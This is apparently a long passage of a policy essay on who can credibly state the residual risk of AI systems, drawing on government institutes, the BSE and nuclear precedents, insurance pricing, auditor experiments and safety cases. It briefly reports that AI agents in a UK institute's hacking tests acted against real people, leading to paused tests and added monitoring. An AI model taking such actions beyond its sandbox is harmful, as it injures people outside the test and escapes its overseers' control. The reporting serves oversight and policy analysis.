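A publicly funded institute does not depend on client fees or donor grants. If it had a legal power to enter companies, it would also avoid the largest weakness in METR's position, which is that a company can end the relationship. Voters can remove a government that misleads them, but they have no such power over a company or a nonprofit.

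No existing body combines all of these. The UK institute has public money and access to secrets but no power to compel. The EU can compel, but its member states retain responsibility for national security and hold most of the related intelligence. CAISI's role is narrower than it was. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) note in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study supported by Google, that CAISI's 2025 mandate concentrates on national security, including hidden weaknesses in adversaries' systems.

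Voters can't hold a government institute to account if their representatives struggle to get a meeting with it, as can happen in practice. Byrne (2026), the chair of a House of Commons committee, complained in the letter *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the UK institute had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when members would be away. The committee was studying AI and work, not catastrophic risk, and the cause may have been ordinary disorganization.

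### Reasons for a government to understate

Governments want the AI industry to grow. In a Lords debate in July 2026, a minister described the institute's safety work and a planned "regulation for growth" bill in the same answer (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Byrne's letter shows that the AI minister also serves in the department for business and trade. The EU AI Office funds, promotes and polices European AI. FEMA similarly both draws the flood map and sells the insurance.

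Promoting domestic industry can also distort comparisons between countries. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented them as proof that American AI was dominant and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. His department promotes American business, which makes it an awkward judge of a Chinese competitor, though the tests may have been sound and a gap of 94 percent to 8 percent is hard to dismiss.

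An institute that works by agreement with companies also has to keep their goodwill. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as keeping the UK in touch with American and Chinese progress while "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Britain gets much of its influence over foreign companies from the institute's access, and would lose that influence if a harsh verdict led companies to withdraw it. This is a reason to interpret the institute's silence cautiously, but it isn't evidence that the institute has softened a finding.

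CAISI also relies on industry for some of its tools. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a test to help agencies judge the risk from AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first product of a partnership with CAISI, which the article spells "CAISSI". Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. Agencies that use DualChem on Meta's models should say who made the test.

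Dye's argument about silence also applies to public bodies. The UK AI Safety Institute keeps its methods confidential so that developers can't prepare for them, and it wrote after its first year that many of its results contained sensitive material. These are good reasons for secrecy, but secrecy also protects governments from embarrassment. The institute said in 2024 that it couldn't test every released model, so an outsider who finds no result for a model can't tell whether the institute never tested it or tested it and disliked the results.

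The White House has been more secretive. It finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models on August 3, 2026, but did not disclose the document, the measures or the start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). It still hadn't released the framework as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping test questions secret helps keep a test valid, but nobody outside can judge what a pass is worth if the whole framework is secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly objects to accepting AI's outputs on institutional faith instead of verifiable evidence.

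The UK's AI Security Institute has already had to state a risk that it created. In July, AI agents in its hacking tests acted against real people. The institute disclosed the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that the institute had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned its tests, and could resume most of them. The disclosure was prompt and unflattering, but the institute had built the protection that failed and also announced that the repaired version was good enough. The National Cyber Security Centre, which helped with the work, is also part of the government.

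### The agriculture ministry and BSE

Vets at Britain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food identified a new brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), in late 1986. The ministry looked after the farming and food industries and shared responsibility for food safety. In February 1989 a group of scientists under the zoologist Richard Southwood advised the government that the risk to people was remote, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if this assessment was wrong.

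Ministers and officials repeated the reassurance far more often than the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the likely cause of a new fatal brain disease in ten young people. The disease has killed 178 people in the UK.

Lord Phillips, a senior judge, led a public inquiry that reported in October 2000. He found that the government had believed the risk was remote and had not lied, but that it had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake, because people felt betrayed in 1996 and stopped trusting official statements about risk.

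Phillips also found that, despite its double role, the ministry had no policy of favoring farmers at consumers' expense. The BSE case is therefore better evidence that ministers feared alarming the public than that the industry had captured the ministry. The double role still did damage, because people who had lost confidence could easily believe the ministry had been protecting beef sales.

The government's assurances also depended on a safeguard that didn't always work. From November 1989, slaughterhouses had to remove the brain, spinal cord and other risky parts of cattle, but unannounced inspections in 1995 found pieces of spinal cord still on some carcasses. Officials who called beef safe had assumed everyone was following the rule, much as Anthropic assumed in February 2026 that its classifiers were running for everyone.

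The Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000, six months before the Phillips inquiry into BSE reported. The new government had promised to separate food safety from the promotion of farming, and a deadly food poisoning outbreak in Scotland in 1996 had strengthened the case for doing so. The agency reports to Parliament through health ministers instead of agriculture ministers. It has its own board and a legal right to publish its advice.

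The agency soon faced a similar problem. Scientists thought that BSE might have infected sheep, though nobody had found it in the national flock. The agency told the public about the theoretical risk while the question was still open, and did not advise people to stop eating lamb.

The UK AI Security Institute has no comparable right to publish. Its directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, sent *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on November 29, and the government put it online the next day, but no statute would have let them publish it if the prime minister had objected.

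### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging private nuclear power and regulating its safety. Three years later the commission published a study by its Brookhaven laboratory, which estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people. The study didn't calculate how likely such an accident was. In 1964 and 1965 Brookhaven's scientists re-estimated the death toll for the bigger reactors that companies were then planning, and got figures as high as 45,000. The commission did not publish this work until 1973, when critics were using freedom-of-information law to get it.

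Congress split the agency in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety in January 1975, and a separate agency took over reactor development.

Public statements about risk didn't improve at once. In October 1975 the new regulator published the Reactor Safety Study, which its predecessor had commissioned from a team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study made a major advance by estimating probabilities as well as consequences. It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. But its summary rated an accident at any of 100 reactors about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people.

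The study's own figure implied about a 14 percent chance of at least one core melt at 100 reactors over thirty years. This was compatible with the meteorite comparison because the study expected most melts to kill few people or none. Few readers of the comparison, though, would have guessed the 14 percent figure.

After criticism from Congress and outside scientists, the regulator appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In 1978 the group praised the study's method but found that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. It also criticized the peer review and called the summary a poor description of the report. In January 1979, two months before part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the overall risk estimate as reliable.

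The old commission had kept an alarming study private, while its successor published a damaging review of its own study and acted on it. The split probably helped, because the new agency no longer had to promote reactors, but Congress also strengthened freedom-of-information law in 1974 and trusted officials less after Watergate. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island still found some of the old promotional attitude in the regulator's work.

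By 1990 the regulator had published risk estimates for five named nuclear plants, with ranges of uncertainty and outside peer review. It also required operators to examine their own plants for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and it reviewed their findings. A government body can therefore state the residual risk of a particular installation, although this one needed fifteen years after the split to do it well. Reactor engineers had drawings and failure records for pumps and valves, and AI evaluators have nothing as good. The engineers still published risk estimates, even though they had very few serious accidents to count.

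### What the UN panel left undocumented

Being separate from an industry doesn't show that an official body is independent. The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts. In response to the panel's preliminary report in July 2026, Tucker and colleagues, five researchers linked to Umeå University in Sweden, argued that the panel hadn't shown it was independent of companies or governments, though they did not accuse it of serving either.

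| Kind of independence | What the critics could see | What they found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The funders: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | Amounts, conditions and the share given in kind |
| Selection | A shortlist from the UN Secretary-General and appointment by member states | Each member's declaration of interests |
| Access | A warning that developers conduct many safety assessments themselves | How the panel allowed for its own reliance on developers' evidence |
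| Editing | A note that "no member endorses every point" | Who disagreed, about what, and whether governments can change the text |

The gap about evidence matters most for statements of residual risk. A panel with no financial ties to developers can still repeat their optimism if it takes most of its figures from them. The panel needs to say where each important figure came from and what it did to check it.

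Other official bodies disclose more. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' interests, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The IPCC's larger problem is that governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish individual declarations and create a committee that can exclude members with conflicts from a decision. They also want a barrier between the scientists and the UN office that runs the secretariat, because that office has its own policy aims.

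The critics also have interests, which they disclosed. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the group's laboratory receives EU grants. They also think the panel pays too much attention to catastrophic risk and too little to the harm that existing systems do. Better documentation wouldn't settle that dispute about priorities, but a published account of how the panel chose its topics would show readers where the two sides disagree.

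National AI institutes could meet most of the same demands with little effort. They could publish their agreements with developers, a list of every model they have tested, and their senior staff's financial interests. They could also state whether a minister or a company saw each report before release and asked for changes. They could still keep their test questions and classified sources secret, and delay or withhold an entry to protect a company's unreleased model or a security operation.

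## Insurers and the price of risk

No government institute publishes a figure for the total risk from a named AI model. But an insurer has to put a figure on a client's risk before it can sell a policy, and it loses money if that figure is too low.

Suppose a company has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $100 million loss, and its insurer wrongly believes the chance is 0.2 percent. The insurer collects $200,000 a year to cover claims but pays out an average of $1 million. If it overestimates the chance instead, a rival can offer a lower price and take the client. The insurer therefore has a financial reason to avoid both errors, which few other parties have.

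A reader who knows the terms of a policy can work backward from its price:

Implied yearly chance of a full claim = premium × share of premium meant for claims ÷ policy limit

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives a rare public indication of what catastrophic AI cover might cost. After talking to insurers, Trout expected them to charge 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit each year, for limits of up to a few hundred million dollars. Insurers usually aim to spend 40 to 60 percent of their premiums on claims, so these prices imply one claim for the full limit every 17 to 42 years. Insurers add a large margin when they know little about a risk, so this range isn't a forecast. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, but the company did not fund the research.

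An insurer may take years to discover that it has mispriced a risk, because a long period without claims, like a long period without floods, is weak evidence of safety. By then, the employee who set the price may have collected several bonuses and left.

### How little of a catastrophe the premium covers

An insurer prices only what it has promised to pay. Suppose an AI developer has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $100 billion catastrophe, which is an average loss of $100 million a year. If the developer's policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer's average payout is $500,000 a year, so the premium reflects about 0.5 percent of the risk.

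| Policy limit | Insurer's average yearly payout | Share of the risk in the premium |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0.1 million | 0.1% |
| $500 million | $0.5 million | 0.5% |
| $2 billion | $2 million | 2% |
| $20 billion | $20 million | 20% |
| No limit | $100 million | 100% |

Trout estimates that even the most heavily insured companies have no more than $20 billion of cover in total. Insurers can't promise much more than that to one client without endangering their ability to pay other clients.

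The limit also means that the developer would get a discount only for making a catastrophe less likely. If the developer found a way to keep the catastrophe to $10 billion, the average yearly loss would fall by 90 percent, but the insurer would still expect to pay $0.5 million.

Smaller claims can obscure catastrophic risk in an insurer's average payout. Suppose the same policy also covers a 5 percent yearly chance of a $20 million loss, which adds $1 million to the average yearly payout. If the chance of catastrophe doubled, the average total loss would nearly double, from $101 million to $201 million a year, but the insurer's average payout would rise by only a third, from $1.5 million to $2 million.

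Exclusions reduce the covered share further. Trout considers it nearly certain that developers' existing policies exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. If half the chance of the $100 billion catastrophe came from infrastructure failure, the $500 million policy would cover only 0.25 percent of the risk. Policies also limit the payout for a single mistake, however many people sue over it.

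Even without exclusions, liability insurance covers only what a court would make the developer pay, which can be much less than the harm. Victims may be unable to prove which company's model hurt them, and nobody could file a claim after a disaster that left no survivors.

### Why the price can be wrong

Insurers have a mixed record on rare disasters. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and Chicago's O'Hare Airport later paid more than 275 times as much as before for each dollar of cover. Life insurers coped fairly well with COVID-19 because they had planned for pandemics, but many business-interruption insurers had not considered long lockdowns. Trout concludes from these cases that insurers can handle uncertain risks they have thought about but fail badly on those they haven't.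 A low premium can therefore mean either that the risk is small or that the insurer never considered it.

AI can also cause many losses at once. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a faulty AI vision system that passes a whole run of defective products, leading to thousands of identical claims. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer will usually pay between 7 and 13 claims a year. If all the clients depend on one model that fails for everyone at once, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is $10 million a year in both cases, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second and has to charge for it. A client may therefore pay a higher premium because many other clients use the same model, even if its own risk is no greater.

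Competition can push prices too low. Insurers entering a new market want clients and data on losses, so they may charge less than the risk warrants and correct the price later. Large companies can avoid the market by insuring themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that covers only its parent. A captive's premium reflects the builder's own estimate of its risk.

Outsiders rarely see the price of commercial liability insurance because the insurer and client negotiate it privately. A premium also means little without the policy's limit, its exclusions and the amount the client must pay first. Federal flood premiums are easier to find, but a reader can learn little from them about a particular levee.

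### The AI insurance market in late 2026

For years, most business policies didn't mention AI, so insurers could have to pay for AI losses they had not priced. This began to change in January 2026, when the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation when they arise out of generative AI. The other two remove only part of that cover.

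In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. By August 2026 an insurance lawyer told Jergler that more insurers were filing to use the standard exclusions. The same month, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force and no product from state-licensed insurers to replace the lost cover. The number of records doesn't show what share of businesses had lost cover. Most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI in September, according to a think-tank report covered in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

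Industry leaders disagreed about how far AI exclusions should go. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so Marsh has an interest in keeping it available. Evan Greenberg, who runs the insurer Chubb, thought the industry could treat AI as it had treated earlier emerging risks (Hemenway, 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*). The history of cyber insurance offers some support for his view. Lyons describes how insurers first excluded hacking losses from ordinary policies and then built a large market in separate cyber cover.

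An exclusion is much less informative than a price. The standard wording is the same whether an insurer excludes AI because it thinks the danger is great, because it can't estimate the danger, or because too many of its clients use the same few models.

Specialist insurers have begun to sell some of the missing cover. AIUC combines insurance with a safety standard called AIUC-1, which has 50 requirements, and audits against it. AIUC ties its underwriting to the audit results, according to Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes startups. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), based on an interview with AIUC's co-founder, describes a policy that covers ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software, for financial losses from false outputs and data leaks.

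Combining auditing and insurance could make the audit more credible, because an auditor that also pays claims loses money if it passes an unsafe product. But traditional insurers back AIUC's policies. If they pay most of the claims while AIUC earns fees for audits and sales, AIUC has less reason to be strict. AIUC could help readers judge its audits by publishing the share of each claim it pays. It should also disclose its ties to AI developers in each audit, since Fortune (2025) lists Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann among the investors in AIUC's $15 million first funding round.

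ElevenLabs' policy covers the kind of loss a business might have in an ordinary year. Catastrophic cover was scarce when Trout wrote in late 2025, and he or she expected the market to fail for limits much above $500 million. There has been little sign of improvement since. In October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) also reports that the company had promised some customers unlimited compensation, and that its insurance hadn't fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. If insurance can't fully cover a copyright dispute, its price can't reflect much of the cost of a catastrophe.

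### Seventy years of nuclear insurance

In nuclear power, the government built an insurance system around a risk that insurers wouldn't fully cover. In the 1950s, American utilities were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could bankrupt them. Insurers formed a pool that offered $60 million of cover, although no other American industry had ever had more than $15 million. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required reactor owners to have insurance and capped what they could owe the public.

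The pool is now called American Nuclear Insurers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current amounts. If damage exceeds the pool's coverage, every owner must contribute for each of its reactors, wherever the accident happened.

| Part of the damage | Who pays | What owners pay in advance |
|---|---|---|
| First $500 million | The insurers' pool | A premium based on the site's risk |
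| About the next $15.8 billion | The owners of all 95 covered reactors | A small flat fee |
| Anything more | Congress decides | Nothing |

Only the price of the insurers' part varies with the reactor. The premium depends mostly on the reactor's size and location, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress whose insurance chapter relies heavily on material from the pool. Insurers also compare the reactor's operating record with those of all the others they cover. There have been too few accidents for a statistical estimate, so they set the price largely by judgment.

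The pool's inspections seem to add information. Inspectors' findings can raise a site's premium, and Trout cites research showing that these surcharges correlate with both the regulator's reports and a private industry safety index. This suggests that the inspectors notice real differences between plants, but it doesn't prove that they can predict accidents.

In one case, premiums seem to have been a useful warning. In 1981, researchers inferred from nuclear insurance premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated one core melt every 20,000 reactor-years. Trout cites a 1992 study of past accidents that found the insurers' figure more accurate.

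But the insurers' figure of 1 core melt in 400 reactor-years doesn't fit the later record. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core melt, when that rate would have produced about ten. Safer plants may explain much of the difference. Insurers also charge more than the average loss they expect, so inferring the risk from the price tends to overstate it.

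The pool refunds part of what it charges if claims are low. For 2008, it charged $76 million and returned $53 million ten years later, so the final price was 30 percent of the original. The refund matters to anyone who treats the first price as an estimate of risk.

Arceneaux and colleagues report that the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan also didn't change premiums or reserves, although one insurer left the pool. The insurers may have judged that the accident revealed little about American plants, or premiums may adjust slowly to new evidence.

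### What the liability cap removes

In 2019 owners paid a flat $30,000 per reactor toward the second layer of protection, however well the reactor was run. The larger cost comes after an accident, when owners can owe up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5 percent surcharge. This gives each owner a reason to care about safety at other owners' plants, but it sets no price in advance that the public could read as a statement of risk.

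If an accident caused $50 billion of damage, insurers would pay 1 percent and reactor owners about 32 percent. Congress would have to decide what to do about the remaining two-thirds. Neither the owners nor the insurers would have paid anything in advance for that part, so no premium reflects it.

The pool argues that the cap makes more insurance available. Under the act, one policy covers the plant's operator and nearly anyone else who contributed to an accident. Without a cap, suppliers would want their own policies, and insurers, who could then face several claims for the same accident, would probably offer less cover to each client. The argument is reasonable, but the pool benefits from the cap.

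Adjusted for inflation, the insurers' share hasn't grown. The original $60 million was worth $546 million in 2019 dollars, more than the $450 million the pool offered that year. Three Mile Island, the worst accident at an American commercial reactor, cost the pool about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within its limit. The system has never had to pay for an accident large enough for the cap to matter.

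### Can insurers regulate AI?

Insurance can make a company less careful, because the insurer will pay for its mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers can counter it by inspecting clients, setting conditions, charging more for dangerous behavior and making clients pay part of each loss. The debate is about whether these efforts prevent more harm than the insurance encourages.

In 2012 the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers can do some of a regulator's work. They cited insurers that enforced safety codes, audited clients, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter rules. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 with cases in which insurers underpriced risk to win business, failed to work together, or encouraged clients to complete checklists and hide information.

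Both sides cite cyber insurance. In 2017 two large attacks cost insurers about $3 billion, yet cyber claims amounted to only 32.4 percent of American cyber premiums that year. Trout sees this as evidence that insurers can price a new risk. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that insurance will do much for AI safety, emphasize that cyber insurers struggle to tell careful clients from careless ones.

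If two AI developers have yearly accident risks of 0.5 percent and 1.5 percent, an insurer can charge both for a 1 percent risk and still collect the right total. Its profits would look healthy, but its premiums wouldn't show that one developer's risk is three times the other's. Someone who wants to know the residual risk from a particular developer's models needs the individual figures.

Trout responds that insurers don't need precise prices to improve safety. Many cyber insurers refuse to cover companies that don't use a second login check, and an AI insurer could likewise require specific protections. Even a crude premium that rises with a model's use could discourage a developer from releasing the model too widely too soon. These are good reasons to have insurers enforce basic precautions, but they don't make the premium a reliable estimate of risk.

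In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout uses nuclear power as a precedent for compulsory AI insurance. The 2025 article proposes that a few leading developers carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. Insurers couldn't exclude failures of critical infrastructure or attacks with biological weapons, and developers couldn't use captives (insurers they own). Trout warns that a broader requirement with a limit of about $100 million and many exclusions allowed would achieve little, because insurers would exclude the worst risks.

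In the example of the $100 billion catastrophe, the premium for the $2 billion policy would reflect only 2 percent of the risk. The better argument for the proposal is that an insurer with $2 billion at stake would have enough reason to employ experts and insist on seeing how a developer's safeguards work. It might have caught a problem like Anthropic leaving filters off for its contractors.

Trout would prefer the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its clients. The mutual could borrow engineers from AI companies, where most of the expertise is. Each member would have a reason to report another's carelessness, because all would share the cost of an accident. But the members would also all want low premiums and a reassuring public message. If they were all too optimistic about the same danger, no member would gain by correcting the price. A mutual would therefore need an outside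 check on its estimates, much as a single developer does.

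## Rules for choosing, paying and publishing an examiner

An outside examiner's report can depend on who chooses and pays the examiner, as economists found in an experiment on factories in Gujarat, India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, as a local sponsor hires the engineer who certifies its levee. On paper, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could bar firms that filed false reports.

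*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audits unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants for new rules, which ran for two years:

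- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

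The colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings showed that 59 percent did. The auditors had placed 73 percent of plants just under that limit, whereas the colleges found 19 percent there. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

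The new rules cut these false readings by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new rules still reported 39 percent of plants as just under the particle limit, while the colleges found 14 percent in that range.

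Pollution also fell, almost entirely at the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Accurate statements of risk may also change little unless someone acts on them. In Natomas, for example, building continued after the warnings.

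The experiment can't show how much each rule contributed, because every plant in the new system was subject to all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep a higher fee and skip the work. Auditors known for leniency would still win clients if they weren't randomly assigned, and random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover an honest audit. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus, but the researchers didn't randomize its timing.

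The new rules changed how plants got their auditors, but a plant could still file no audit. In each of the two years, about 30 percent of the plants under these rules filed none, often because they claimed to be exempt.

### Using the Gujarat rules elsewhere

A second team can check a chimney's emissions by measuring them again ten days later. A levee's yearly chance of breach and an AI model's chance of causing a catastrophe can't be measured this way, so the team would recheck the facts behind those estimates. For a levee, it might drill for new soil samples or survey the height of a wall. For an AI model, it might rerun a test or confirm that a filter is on for every group of users.

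Between June 2006 and January 2011, about 250 levees a year kept their accreditation through FEMA's provisional process. Rechecking one in five would have taken only about 50 visits a year.

AI would need a higher recheck rate because there are few companies to examine. An audit team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants a year. If each audit had an independent 20 percent chance of a recheck, a team with 15 plants would have a 96 percent chance of being rechecked at least once. At the same rate, an evaluator that examined four AI developers would have a 59 percent chance.

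The length of a random assignment also has to suit the work. A new evaluator may need months to understand an AI company's systems, so assigning a new one at random every year would waste much of what the last one had learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is costly. An AI evaluator might serve for three years, while a different team repeats a sample of its checks each year.

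### When the rated party starts to pay

A bond rating is closer to a statement of residual risk than a pollution reading is, because nobody can check the chance of default when the agency publishes it. Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging bond issuers, as its rival Moody's already did. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used Moody's rating of the same bond as a benchmark for S&P's.

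While investors paid for S&P's ratings, those ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed. They rose only for bonds where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, either because it expected higher fees or because the issuer's credit was weaker. A general change in S&P's standards would be unlikely to produce that pattern. But S&P didn't switch at random, and higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate.

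The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends charging issuers for credit ratings. It argues that this gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, and that higher-rated mortgage securities defaulted less often even around the 2008 financial crisis. The default record supports the order of the ratings but not their level, because higher-rated securities would still default less often if an agency rated every security one grade too high.

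Charging the people who use the risk estimates creates a different conflict of interest. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarizes research that found ratings biased toward the positions held by the investors who paid for them. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. An insurer that paid for AI evaluations might similarly prefer high risk estimates when setting a premium and low ones when reassuring its own investors. A central pool of funding works better if its managers gain nothing from a high or low estimate.

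*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions of dollars from consulting for Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, roughly half of it for consulting. This was less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was a huge client for the Houston partners who ran the audit. A limit on how much of a firm's income comes from one client can therefore miss the people under the most pressure.

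Congress responded in 2002 by creating a body to inspect and discipline the auditors of public companies and by restricting the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit. It didn't require companies to change audit firms regularly, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had supported this. Companies still hire and pay their auditors.

### What happens when advisers disclose a conflict

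The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah found in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on such conflicts includes disclosure.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) used jars of coins to test the disclosure of conflicts of interest. Advisers who had looked closely at a jar helped people who had seen it only briefly from a distance to guess its value. On average, the advisers suggested about $16 when they earned more for accurate guesses, about $20 when they secretly earned more for high guesses, and about $24 when they had to disclose that incentive. The people guessing discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the higher suggestions.

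Disclosure can have this effect because advisers feel they have given fair warning, or because they exaggerate more to offset the discount they expect listeners to apply. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both explanations in later experiments. The cheap-talk model described earlier assumes a fixed bias, but if disclosure raised it from 0.05 to 0.1, the speaker could convey only two levels of risk instead of three, and "low" would cover 70 percent of the scale.

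Other experiments suggest that feedback, penalties and professional norms can limit the damage. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the favorable results apply widely, because disclosure works best in experiments where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. A levee engineer or AI evaluator with a conflict may sincerely believe a reassuring estimate and may get no feedback for years.

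Deck and Tracy suggest in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. This works if the client is the person who relies on the advice. In Gujarat, auditors competed to work for the plants they were supposed to examine, which pushed fees below the cost of an honest audit.

Examiners should still disclose their conflicts. Readers can't take into account a company's power to veto METR's review unless they know about it. But disclosure is a poor substitute for a rule that can remove the conflict, such as a ban on owning shares in the examined company.

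### Why the operator should write the safety case

An operator usually knows its system best and is held responsible for accidents. In Britain, regulations for oil platforms, railways and military aircraft have required a "safety case", an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The operator normally has to make this argument, which forces its staff to look for hazards they can then fix. If an outsider made the argument, managers could treat safety as someone else's job. Anthropic's risk reports take a similar approach, with numbered claims and supporting evidence.

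But a safety case can become paperwork. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refueling and reached a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the senior barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

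BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work on the Nimrod's safety case. It left 40 percent of the hazards unresolved, including the fire hazard that would destroy the aircraft, and deliberately didn't tell the Ministry of Defence how many were unresolved. The ministry's team later classed the fire risk as "tolerable". Many people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

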